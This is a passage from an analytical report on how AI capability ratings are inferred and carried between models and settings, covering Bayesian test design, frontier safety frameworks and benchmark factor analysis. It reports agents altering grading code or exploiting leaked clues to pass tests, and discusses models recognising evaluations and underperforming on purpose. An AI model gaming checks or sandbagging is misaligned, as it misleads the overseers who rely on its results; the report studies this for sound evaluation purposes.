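Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that clean results are nearly worthless, and calculates their value by comparing how probable a result is under two hypotheses, for example that a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable under the lower rate, so a rater who began with even odds should favour the lower rate by 14 to 1. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1. When the lower rate is half the higher one, shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts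 if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur correctly finds that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output when the higher of the two candidate rates is above about 0.13%. This is easy to misread, because a single harmful output can also be evidence for the lower rate. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, we would expect about five harmful outputs at 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, so seeing only one favors 0.5%. A clean result outweighs an incriminating one only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

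These hypotheses are also about how often a model does something, not whether it can. On capability, Kaur concludes, much as Barnett and Thiergart do, that a harmful output testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of it, while a clean benchmark result is almost no evidence that the model is incapable.

The more useful part of Kaur's reply concerns skilled testing. A failure is strong evidence if the test would probably have succeeded had the ability been there. Suppose an expert team's campaign finds a capability in 90% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine:

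(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9

A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match this when distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But a high success rate alone is not enough. If the team also reported the capability in 85% of the models that lacked it, a failed campaign would divide the odds that a model has the capability by only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative, and Kaur does not estimate them for any real team.

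A laboratory can measure the first percentage with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Reporting this would partly answer Barnett and Thiergart's objection that nobody can tell when elicitation is optimal, because testers don't need the optimum if they know how often their method works on comparable models. However, the capability must be as easy to elicit in the new model as in the reference model, and it won't be if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

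### The cost of each mistake

Probabilities alone can't determine which capabilities a rater should assume. The rater also has to compare two possible mistakes. A false alarm, at cost F, is assuming a capability that the model lacks. A miss, at cost M, is failing to assume one that it has. If the probability of the capability is p, then:

- assuming it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F;
- not assuming it has an expected cost of pM.

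Assuming the capability is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

A rater might estimate a 30% chance that a model that has repaired small scripts in an office could also attack a hospital's network. Whether that chance is high enough to affect the model's rating depends on the consequences of rating it wrongly.

| Cost of a miss | Probability needed | Expected cost of assuming | Expected cost of not assuming |
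|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times a false alarm | 5% | 0.7F | 5.7F |
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | 0.7F | 0.3F |

The rater should assume the capability in the first row but not in the second, even though the evidence is the same in both. The rater doesn't need to know precisely how bad each error is, since a 30% chance is enough to assume the capability whenever a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

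This is a problem for the second half of the one-way rule, which withholds upward transfer. If a developer protects only against the capabilities it assumes, then in the first row, following the rule has eight times the expected cost of ignoring it. The more severe the hazard, the lower the probability needed to justify protection, and the more often the rule leads to the wrong decision. A precautionary rating would avoid the problem, but the rule only permits one, whereas for severe hazards the cost calculation often requires it.

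For competence ratings, by contrast, a false alarm (trusting a model that can't do the job) usually does more harm than a miss (doing without one that could). If a ruined payroll costs 19 times as much as the work the model would have saved, the employer needs at least a 95% chance that the model can do the job. A 30% chance is far too low, so the second half of the rule gives the right answer here.

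A rater can also commission another test. In the first row, a test that was always right would be worth up to 0.7F, the expected loss from the best decision without it. An imperfect test can also change the decision. One failed campaign by the expert team described above would lower the probability from 30% to 4.5%, just below the 5% needed, while a successful one would raise it to 79%.

Kaur derives the same decision rule in terms of odds and uses it to set the size of a test. A regulator who starts from even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts when the higher of the two rates is 1%, but 92,097 when it is 0.01%. Existing public benchmarks could meet the first requirement, but the largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has only 2,100 questions, far too few for the second.

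*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies similar priorities to experiments on uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model's help. It considers missing a dangerous increase worse than raising a false alarm, so it recommends enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one. It also objects to treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety, because a study with a handful of participants will often miss a large difference. Instead, it recommends that researchers set limits in advance and use an equivalence test to show that the effect lies within them.

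Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend correcting for testing many capabilities at once, while Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. Both recommendations guard against missing a dangerous capability, but they start from opposite assumptions. In an uplift study, the researcher presumes that the model gives no extra help, so a strict correction makes it harder to show that the model is dangerous. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presume that the capability is present, so the same correction makes it harder to show that the model is safe.

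The cost formula works poorly when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 999 times as bad, a 0.1% chance that the model has the capability is enough to justify the highest rating, and few testers could ever show that the probability was lower than that. Nearly every model would then get the highest rating in every dangerous domain, and the ratings would no longer help anyone decide which models need more protection. False alarms also hurt people other than the developer, such as a hospital's security staff when a model refuses to help them find a flaw. When a miss would be this harmful, raters need better tests as well as a lower threshold for a high rating.

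### Successes that mislead

A success is strong evidence of a capability only if the model used that capability to succeed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects cases in which agents succeeded by other means. Some found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. Others read a project's later history to copy the repair they were supposed to write, or altered the grading code so that it reported a success.

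Failures need as much checking as successes because they can hide ability, and the same review found many that did. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often raised performance by over 10%. One scoring bug led evaluators to underestimate a model by 16%. On a simulated airline help desk, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of what leading agents could do, measured by success in all five attempts.

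OpenAI reports two flawed tests of GPT-6 Astra. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the source code, a description of the vulnerability and the patch that fixed it, and has to produce a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the given vulnerability, then recalled a different one, published the following year, and used that to run its own code.

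The attack did break into that version of V8, but it was much weaker evidence that Astra could turn an unfamiliar flaw into an attack, because Astra had remembered part of the answer. OpenAI thinks the overall score may be inflated and built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. The new results supported much the same conclusion, although the old test had overstated the evidence for it. Another benchmark in the report, ExploitGym, reduces the problem by having a second AI agent check that each attack used the intended flaw.

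In the other flawed test, the model received five candidate proteins and had to predict which would bind to a target. Exactly one did, but the instructions didn't give the number. OpenAI found that some intermediate versions of the model had inferred the number from the name of an environment variable (a setting stored on the test computer), which included "single_true". That clue reduces the possible answers from 32 combinations to five without requiring any knowledge of biology.

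The clue didn't help the released Astra, which scored 0.0%, as did a helpful-only version. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. A model that named one protein at random would be right about a fifth of the time, so a score of exactly zero probably reflects how Astra answered as well as its knowledge. OpenAI retired the test.

How much a suspect success should raise the probability that a model has a capability depends on how often models without it would pass the test. Suppose a rater thinks the probability is 10%, and a model with the capability would certainly pass. If 5% of models without it would pass through leaks or shortcuts, a pass raises the probability to 69%. If careful checking of the logs cuts the 5% to 0.1%, a pass raises it to 99%. For a severe hazard, 69% is more than enough to justify adding protections, but it is not enough to justify putting the model in charge of anything.

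### A precedent in chemicals law

European law has long treated positive and negative results from substitute tests differently. REACH, the European Union's regulation on registering and assessing chemicals, requires companies to submit results from standard tests, some of them on animals. Its Annex XI lets companies use other evidence in some cases, such as results from in vitro tests, which use cells or tissue outside a living body.

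Under point 1.4 of Annex XI, as reproduced on reachonline.eu, results from suitable in vitro methods may indicate that a substance has a dangerous property. If they don't, the company must normally still confirm the negative result with the standard test. But a positive result may also need confirmation, depending on the potential risk, and the site's full copy of the annex, *ANNEX XI*, shows that a company can skip confirming a negative one if it meets certain conditions, including one on the method's scientific standing.

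The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/979* (2021) rewrote other parts of the annex but left this duty in place. Under the regulation, the asymmetry doesn't apply to every kind of evidence. A single insensitive test can't establish that a substance lacks a property, but a company may conclude that the substance "has or has not" the property when several independent sources together carry enough weight.

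The regulation still requires negative in vitro results to be confirmed, but the Commission proposed deleting that requirement in April 2025, according to HEAL, EEB and CHEM Trust's *Comments on the proposed amendments for REACH Annex XI* (2025). The three health and environmental groups opposed the change, arguing that in vitro tests may not reproduce how a body breaks down a substance and may miss a brief period when a developing organism is especially vulnerable. They added that regulators can currently classify a substance from in vitro results alone only for very specific hazards, such as damage to genes. If negative results were to count as proof of absence, they said, positive ones should always lead to classification. The requirement also faces pressure from the wider effort to end animal testing, for which the Commission published a roadmap in June 2026.

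Under REACH, somebody has to run the more demanding test before drawing the conclusion from a negative result on a substitute test. The one-way rule treats a success in a low-risk setting in much the same way. A chemical company can usually run the more demanding test because the standard test exists, but an AI developer often can't, since nobody can safely confirm a negative result by letting a model help build a real biological weapon. The developer has to decide on protections while the question is still open, using the probability and the costs.

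## How frontier safety frameworks carry ratings between models and settings

The largest AI developers have published their procedures for making such decisions. A frontier safety framework describes how a company checks whether its most advanced models could cause severe harm, and which safeguards it will use if they could. A company may release a dozen versions of a model into hundreds of products and can't test every combination in full, so each framework has to let the company use some findings in place of further tests, though none has a chapter on transfer.

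### When a new version keeps an old rating

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is based on critical capability levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets each level by identifying the main routes to a harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. The framework has critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which mark a risk of significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons and another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to exploit details of the setting it is working in.

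Google DeepMind normally assesses a new frontier model against these levels before releasing it outside the company. It fully assesses a later version again only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether this is needed, staff examine the version's origin, size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

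The company thus applies the finding that the previous version was below a critical level to the new version, using general scores as a proxy for dangerous ability. This works if one underlying ability drives both. It could fail if the company trained a version further on writing software attacks, because its mathematics and reading scores might hardly change. The light tests could detect the gain in attack ability, but the framework makes them optional.

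Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which guards against small gains adding up unnoticed. Suppose ten successive versions each score two points higher than the one before. Each looks like a minor update, but the tenth scores 20 points above the model that the company fully assessed.

The check follows a round of training, so it would not automatically detect improvements from new software around an unchanged model, such as Naptime's scaffolding for GPT-4 Turbo. Google DeepMind tries to allow for such improvements in advance by testing models with the tools and computing power that later systems will probably have.

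### Alert thresholds and buffers

A model can also improve so fast that it crosses a critical level between two assessments. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. The gap between the two is the safety buffer.

In an invented example, the critical level is 80 points on some scale, models gain three points a month, and the company assesses them every six months. The alert threshold then has to be 62 or lower, since a model just under it could gain 18 points before the next assessment. If progress doubles to six points a month, the threshold has to drop to 44, or the company has to assess models every three months. The framework allows for both responses but doesn't specify the size of any buffer.

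When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may plan only to move the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also means that crossing the threshold has no fixed consequence.

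An alert threshold is a limited form of upward transfer. When a model passes a less demanding test, the company prepares for a more demanding capability without recording that the model has it. The one-way rule permits this, just as it permits precautionary ratings.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a numerical buffer by requiring tests that would still give a warning if training were scaled up sixfold. In an October 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company then replaced the sixfold requirement with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results.

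### One rating, different protections

Once a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical level, that rating applies in every deployment, but the required protections vary. For misuse, the company requires deployment safeguards, such as monitoring and checks on users' identities, only when it releases the model to outsiders. For machine-learning research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses, such as letting the model build the company's own security systems. It requires protection against theft of the weights in either case, since a thief could remove the other safeguards.

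The company also considers how widely it will release the model. An office assistant with a few known users may therefore need lighter safeguards than a public chatbot built on the same model, even though both have the same cyber rating. This is close to the downward half of the one-way rule, because the capability finding carries over by default and the company then assesses how much harm the capability could do in the new setting.

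Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the risk would be acceptable even with the model at a critical capability level. This avoids the need to carry over a rating from another model or setting.

If a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model would add little risk. Two models with the same abilities, used in the same setting, could therefore need different protections depending on what other companies had released.

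The evidence the company uses also depends on the domain. Misuse tests have to be conservative because outsiders may work harder than the company's testers to draw out a model's ability to cause harm. The company doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it can use its own record of faster research as evidence about that capability. It is usually hard to know whether testers have seen the best a model can do, and this case is an exception only while no outside group makes a much greater effort.

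### Treating a threshold as crossed

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It defines three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control (people's inability to direct, correct or shut down a model). Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons closely match the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The company has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

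OpenAI rates each domain separately. Its framework has no rule for raising a model's biology tier because the model is at tier 3 for cyberattacks, or the reverse.

Even within a domain, a model can meet the definition of a higher tier without meeting that of a lower one. A model reaches tier 2 for CBRN weapons if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if, with suitable equipment, it can complete the whole engineering process by itself. A model might give an expert an excellent design but be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory work, and it would then meet only the tier 3 definition. A rater who assumed that tier 3 always implied tier 2 would be inferring ability from a ranking of stakes. That assumption could also lead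 to weaker safeguards, because those that stop an expert may differ from those that stop a beginner.

The CBRN label also covers domains with very different amounts of evidence. OpenAI prioritizes testing biological capabilities and notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats, so a CBRN rating implies little about nuclear threats.

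Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on proxy tasks, with scores set in advance that would indicate a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out a tier, because the proxy is easier than the dangerous task and may be a necessary part of it, but a high score doesn't establish that the model has reached the tier.

OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, because the model might do better with more help. Before deciding on a tier, OpenAI also uses other evidence, including expert red-teaming and more expensive tests by outside organisations.

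OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Such a precautionary rating puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a lower one. The previous section's comparison of misses and false alarms supports this approach when a miss would be much worse. However, OpenAI doesn't state how likely a capability must be to count as not ruled out.

A precautionary rating can mislead people who apply it in another setting. Suppose a laboratory manager reads that a model has a High rating in biology and concludes that it would make a competent assistant. If OpenAI gave the rating because its tests were inconclusive, the rating is not evidence of competence. People assessing hazards in the new setting should also treat the hazard as an open question, so a company has to record why it gave the rating as well as the level.

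### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic used to attach required safeguards to capability thresholds, and before releasing a model it had to argue that the model was far enough from them. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

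Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the latest version listed on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they tend to behave and which safeguards are in place, then assesses the remaining risk. The reports still discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold, but only as part of the argument.

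In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that the old system gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Version 3.0 reduced that incentive but also removed the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's approach to risk reports implies that the analysis of a strong model provisionally covers weaker ones. The company publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. Other new models can wait for the next report, where the company may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

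Anthropic made a broader version of this argument in 2025, when it applied the conclusion of a pilot report on sabotage risk to future models within a specified scope. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The inference holds only if the "less capable" model is less capable in every respect that matters for the risk. A small model with extra training in chemistry may not meet this condition. The inference also covers only ability, and a weaker model may be more inclined to misbehave. Anthropic recognised this in its risk report of February 2026, which has separate alignment assessments for a version with reduced refusals and for a model made for government use.

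One of Anthropic's thresholds depends as much on the setting as on the model. It covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for acting on their own. The same model could fall below this threshold on a help desk and cross it, without gaining any new ability, when the company lets it manage the training of its successor. A rater could carry over the finding about the model's capacity for subterfuge, but would have to reassess its access and how heavily people rely on it.

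### AI research as a proxy for other research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development covers any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. For now the company tests only AI research, which it considers the easiest field to assess and probably suited to AI systems' current strengths.

The threshold has two alternative conditions. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI has automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If AI normally improves ninefold a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an improvement of about 81-fold.

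Anthropic tests only AI research, and if a model can't automate that, it infers that the model can't automate research in other fields, such as weapons, either. This inference holds if AI systems are better at AI research than at any of the other fields. AI research is easy to test, which is a good reason to start there but doesn't support the inference.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the inference is probably correct but objects that Anthropic did not argue for it explicitly. METR suggests comparing models with human experts in several fields, or running trials of how much models help researchers in each. It did not investigate the question in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. METR agrees that the model could not fully automate AI research, but is uncertain whether that is enough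 to show that the risk from automated research in general is low.

An example shows why the missing argument matters. Suppose a company is 95% sure that a model can't automate AI research, and 90% sure that, if it can't, it can't automate weapons research either. From these two judgments alone, the company can conclude only that the model has at least an 85.5% chance of being unable to automate weapons research (0.95 × 0.90). If a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company would need to be 95% sure before omitting protections, so 85.5% would not be enough.

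When Anthropic added a capability threshold for AI research in 2024, it noted that this ability might be an early warning of similar abilities in other fields. A positive result in AI research is therefore a reason to test a model in those fields, but it is far from enough to rate the model's abilities there.

### Similarly safe or safer models

The European Union has the most explicit transfer rule. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For example, the developer can skip tests by independent outside evaluators. OpenAI also uses this status as one reason not to update a model's risk report at the regular six-month check.

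The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer also has to know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
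- No known difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards would foreseeably increase the risk.

These conditions resemble the ones derived earlier for settings, where a capability finding carries over if the task is no harder and the model has at least as much help. Here the finding is that the risk is acceptable, so it carries over only if the new model is no more capable and has no more help in causing harm.

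The benchmark condition applies to every score, so a low average isn't enough. Suppose the reference model scores 70 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and 60 on one of protein design. A new model that scores 65 and 58 would meet the condition. A model that scores 40 and 66 would fail it because it is clearly better at protein design, even though its average is 12 points below the reference model's.

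A reference model may count as safe because of its safeguards, even if it would be dangerous without them. Safe status therefore doesn't show that the new model lacks a dangerous capability, and it would be a mistake to carry that status over to a version with weaker safeguards.

The Code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. This is a general requirement for transfer, but the Code leaves developers to show it case by case and doesn't distinguish between upward and downward transfer. Its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. This matters for Appendix 2 because a low score always helps a model qualify. A model that hid its ability on the light benchmarks would easily meet the second condition. Evidence of this tendency should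 then disqualify it under the third condition, provided the developer has looked for it.

Developers behind the frontier can benefit most from this kind of comparison, since stronger models already exist. METR's (2025) template framework for companies includes a section on similarly safe or safer models. In the simplest form of comparison, the developer runs a few broad benchmarks and skips the specialised tests if its model scores well below models that others have already judged safe. Google DeepMind may likewise use general benchmarks to decide whether its models behind the frontier need a full assessment.

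Screening saves a lot of work, and it is probably sound for an ordinary chatbot far behind the frontier. It is least reliable for specialised models, which can have a low general score but a high score in one dangerous field. Even if only one in 200 models below the cut-off had a dangerous capability, developers who screened 50 such models would have a 22% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) of missing at least one. One in 200 may be too high or too low, depending on how strongly scores in different domains are correlated.

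The Frontier Model Forum's assessment practices rely on the same kinds of inference. A relative assessment compares a model with an older one and carries a finding of safety from the older model to the new one. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply a skill that attackers lack, and uses the result to judge whether the model makes the whole attack possible. If the model can't supply the skill, it probably doesn't make the attack possible, though this conclusion doesn't hold for attackers who already have the skill and need the model for another step. If it can, the developer needs further tests, because the attackers may also lack something else.

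### Whether the published evidence supports the ratings

A transferred rating can be no more reliable than the evidence behind the original rating, and critics have found that evidence weak. The case METR examined in most detail is Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Models had scored so high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests were no longer useful. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

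The lowest probability that respondents could choose was "<50%", so even if all of them had chosen it, there could still have been a 49% chance that the model could do the job. That answer would be almost useless to the company in the example above, which needs to be 95% sure. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", surveying more people and using more neutral wording. The survey had introduced its key question as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

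Anthropic contacted the five respondents who initially chose a higher probability. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges and noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no", and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

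METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient. METR was persuaded by its own evaluations and by the model's months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was probably right, but readers could not have established it from the published report. METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it requested no redactions.

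The disagreement over the next report was about the threshold itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

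Anthropic argues, in effect, that AI is changing too fast for fixed tests, so it doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument that outsiders can examine. Williams and Freund see real value in this, particularly because the reports cover models that the company uses only internally, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy guarantees an external review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has significantly redacted the report, although Anthropic's governing trust can request one at other times.

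The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar criticism of the company's reliance on internal judgement. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. That is a fair reason to use judgement, but a weaker defence of conclusions that outsiders can't check, and the problem grows when a company applies one such conclusion to many later versions.

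### Where a one-way rule would be new

The downward half of the one-way rule is already close to normal practice within a domain. A model that reaches a dangerous level in testing keeps that rating in its products, and the company adjusts the protections to the deployment. Applying this half of the rule between domains would be new. None of the three companies raises a model's biology rating because it succeeds at cyberattacks, and the only finding Anthropic carries from one field of research to another is that an ability is absent.

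The rule would also be new for competence ratings, because the companies' thresholds exist to trigger protections.

On its own, the upward half of the rule is weaker than current practice. Alert thresholds and precautionary ratings commit companies to act before anyone has demonstrated the more dangerous capability, while the rule only permits them to. The rule also covers only capabilities that a model has shown, so it doesn't address the inference companies make most often, that a model with unremarkable general scores needs no further testing.

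| Framework or practice | Source of the finding | Target | Direction | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: new versions | Last fully assessed version | Later version | Across versions | No material improvement that undermines the earlier conclusion |
| Google DeepMind: alert thresholds | Result just below a critical level | The critical level, in this model or a later one | Upward, as a warning | Reaching the alert threshold |
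| Google DeepMind: deployments | Rating of the underlying model | Each deployment | Across settings, with protections adjusted | Assessment of the remaining risk |
| OpenAI: precautionary ratings | Inconclusive tests | Higher tier in the same domain | Upward, as a precaution | Inability to rule the tier out |
| Anthropic: risk reports | Most capable model analysed | Similar or weaker models | Downward in general ability | Justification for the grouping |
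| Anthropic: automated research | Inability to automate AI research | Other fields of research | Across domains, absence only | Assumption that AI research comes first |
| EU Code: similarly safe or safer | Reference model with acceptable risk | New model | Across models, for one risk at a time | No higher scores, no new risk scenario and no difference that raises the risk |
| Frontier Model Forum: relative assessment | Older model judged safe | New model | Across models | Comparable or lower benchmark scores |
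| Frontier Model Forum: bottleneck assessment | Inability to supply a missing skill | The whole attack | From part to whole, absence only | Failure on a skill that attackers need |

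## How well benchmark results in one domain predict another

A developer that skips specialised tests because a model has unremarkable general scores assumes that abilities in different domains rise and fall together. If a rater infers that a model can do an easy task because it did a hard one, the rater assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. Both assumptions are empirical, and we can now check them against a large record of benchmark scores.

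### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. Researchers now look for a similar general factor in AI by examining whether models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

Factor analysis uses the correlations between every pair of benchmarks to give each model a hidden score and each benchmark a loading, which is the correlation between that benchmark and the hidden score. If this one score explained everything the benchmarks share, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would imply a correlation of 0.72. A correlation well above the product suggests that the two benchmarks also share something narrower. A related method, principal component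 analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most between models. Item response theory, the source of the formula from educational testing, uses the answers to individual questions. It finds the values for every model's ability and every question's demand that together best fit those answers.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. The main sample was 96 model configurations (a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the total variation, equivalent to 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks. In random data of the same size, it would rarely capture the equivalent of more than 1.79 benchmarks. Even the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or work with tools did not form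 a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

Other studies also find one dominant factor but disagree about its size. The table compares Zhu's result with results from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026), and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress).

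| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks | Almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

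For human intelligence tests, Krakauer gives a typical share of 40–60%. The figures for models aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores. Still, the share is lowest for Epoch AI's collection, which has the most varied tests, including video questions, computer use and a factory-building game as well as mathematics and code. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant aspects of intelligence, and partly blames poor coverage for the disagreement over whether language models have one factor or three. For example, a factor analysis can't detect a separate ability for laboratory work if none of the benchmarks involve it.

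The general factor may also be weakening as developers specialise. Krakauer found that its share on four older benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But the later figure comes from only four models, and Zhu's larger and more recent sample still has one dominant factor.

### Why benchmarks agree

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from newer models being better at nearly everything. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 between categories. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, since a 2019 model will score below a 2025 one on almost any test.

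The correlation between two benchmarks depends on how widely the models being compared vary in general ability. Suppose each benchmark score is a model's general ability plus an independent error with a variance of 1. Across several years of models, general ability has a variance of 9, so the two benchmarks correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Among models released in the same month, ability has a variance of only 1, and the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A rater comparing a new model with others released that month has to use 0.5, even if the published correlation is 0.9.

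Zhu's data show the same effect. Release timing and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in scores on the four work benchmarks. Removing the trend with release date from all 12 benchmarks cut the general factor's share of their common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The general factor still dominated, but the sample was too small to measure the drop precisely (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5).

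Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers train all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for transfer because, if the contingent explanation is right, the correlation could fail for any ability that developers had no commercial reason to train or had deliberately removed.

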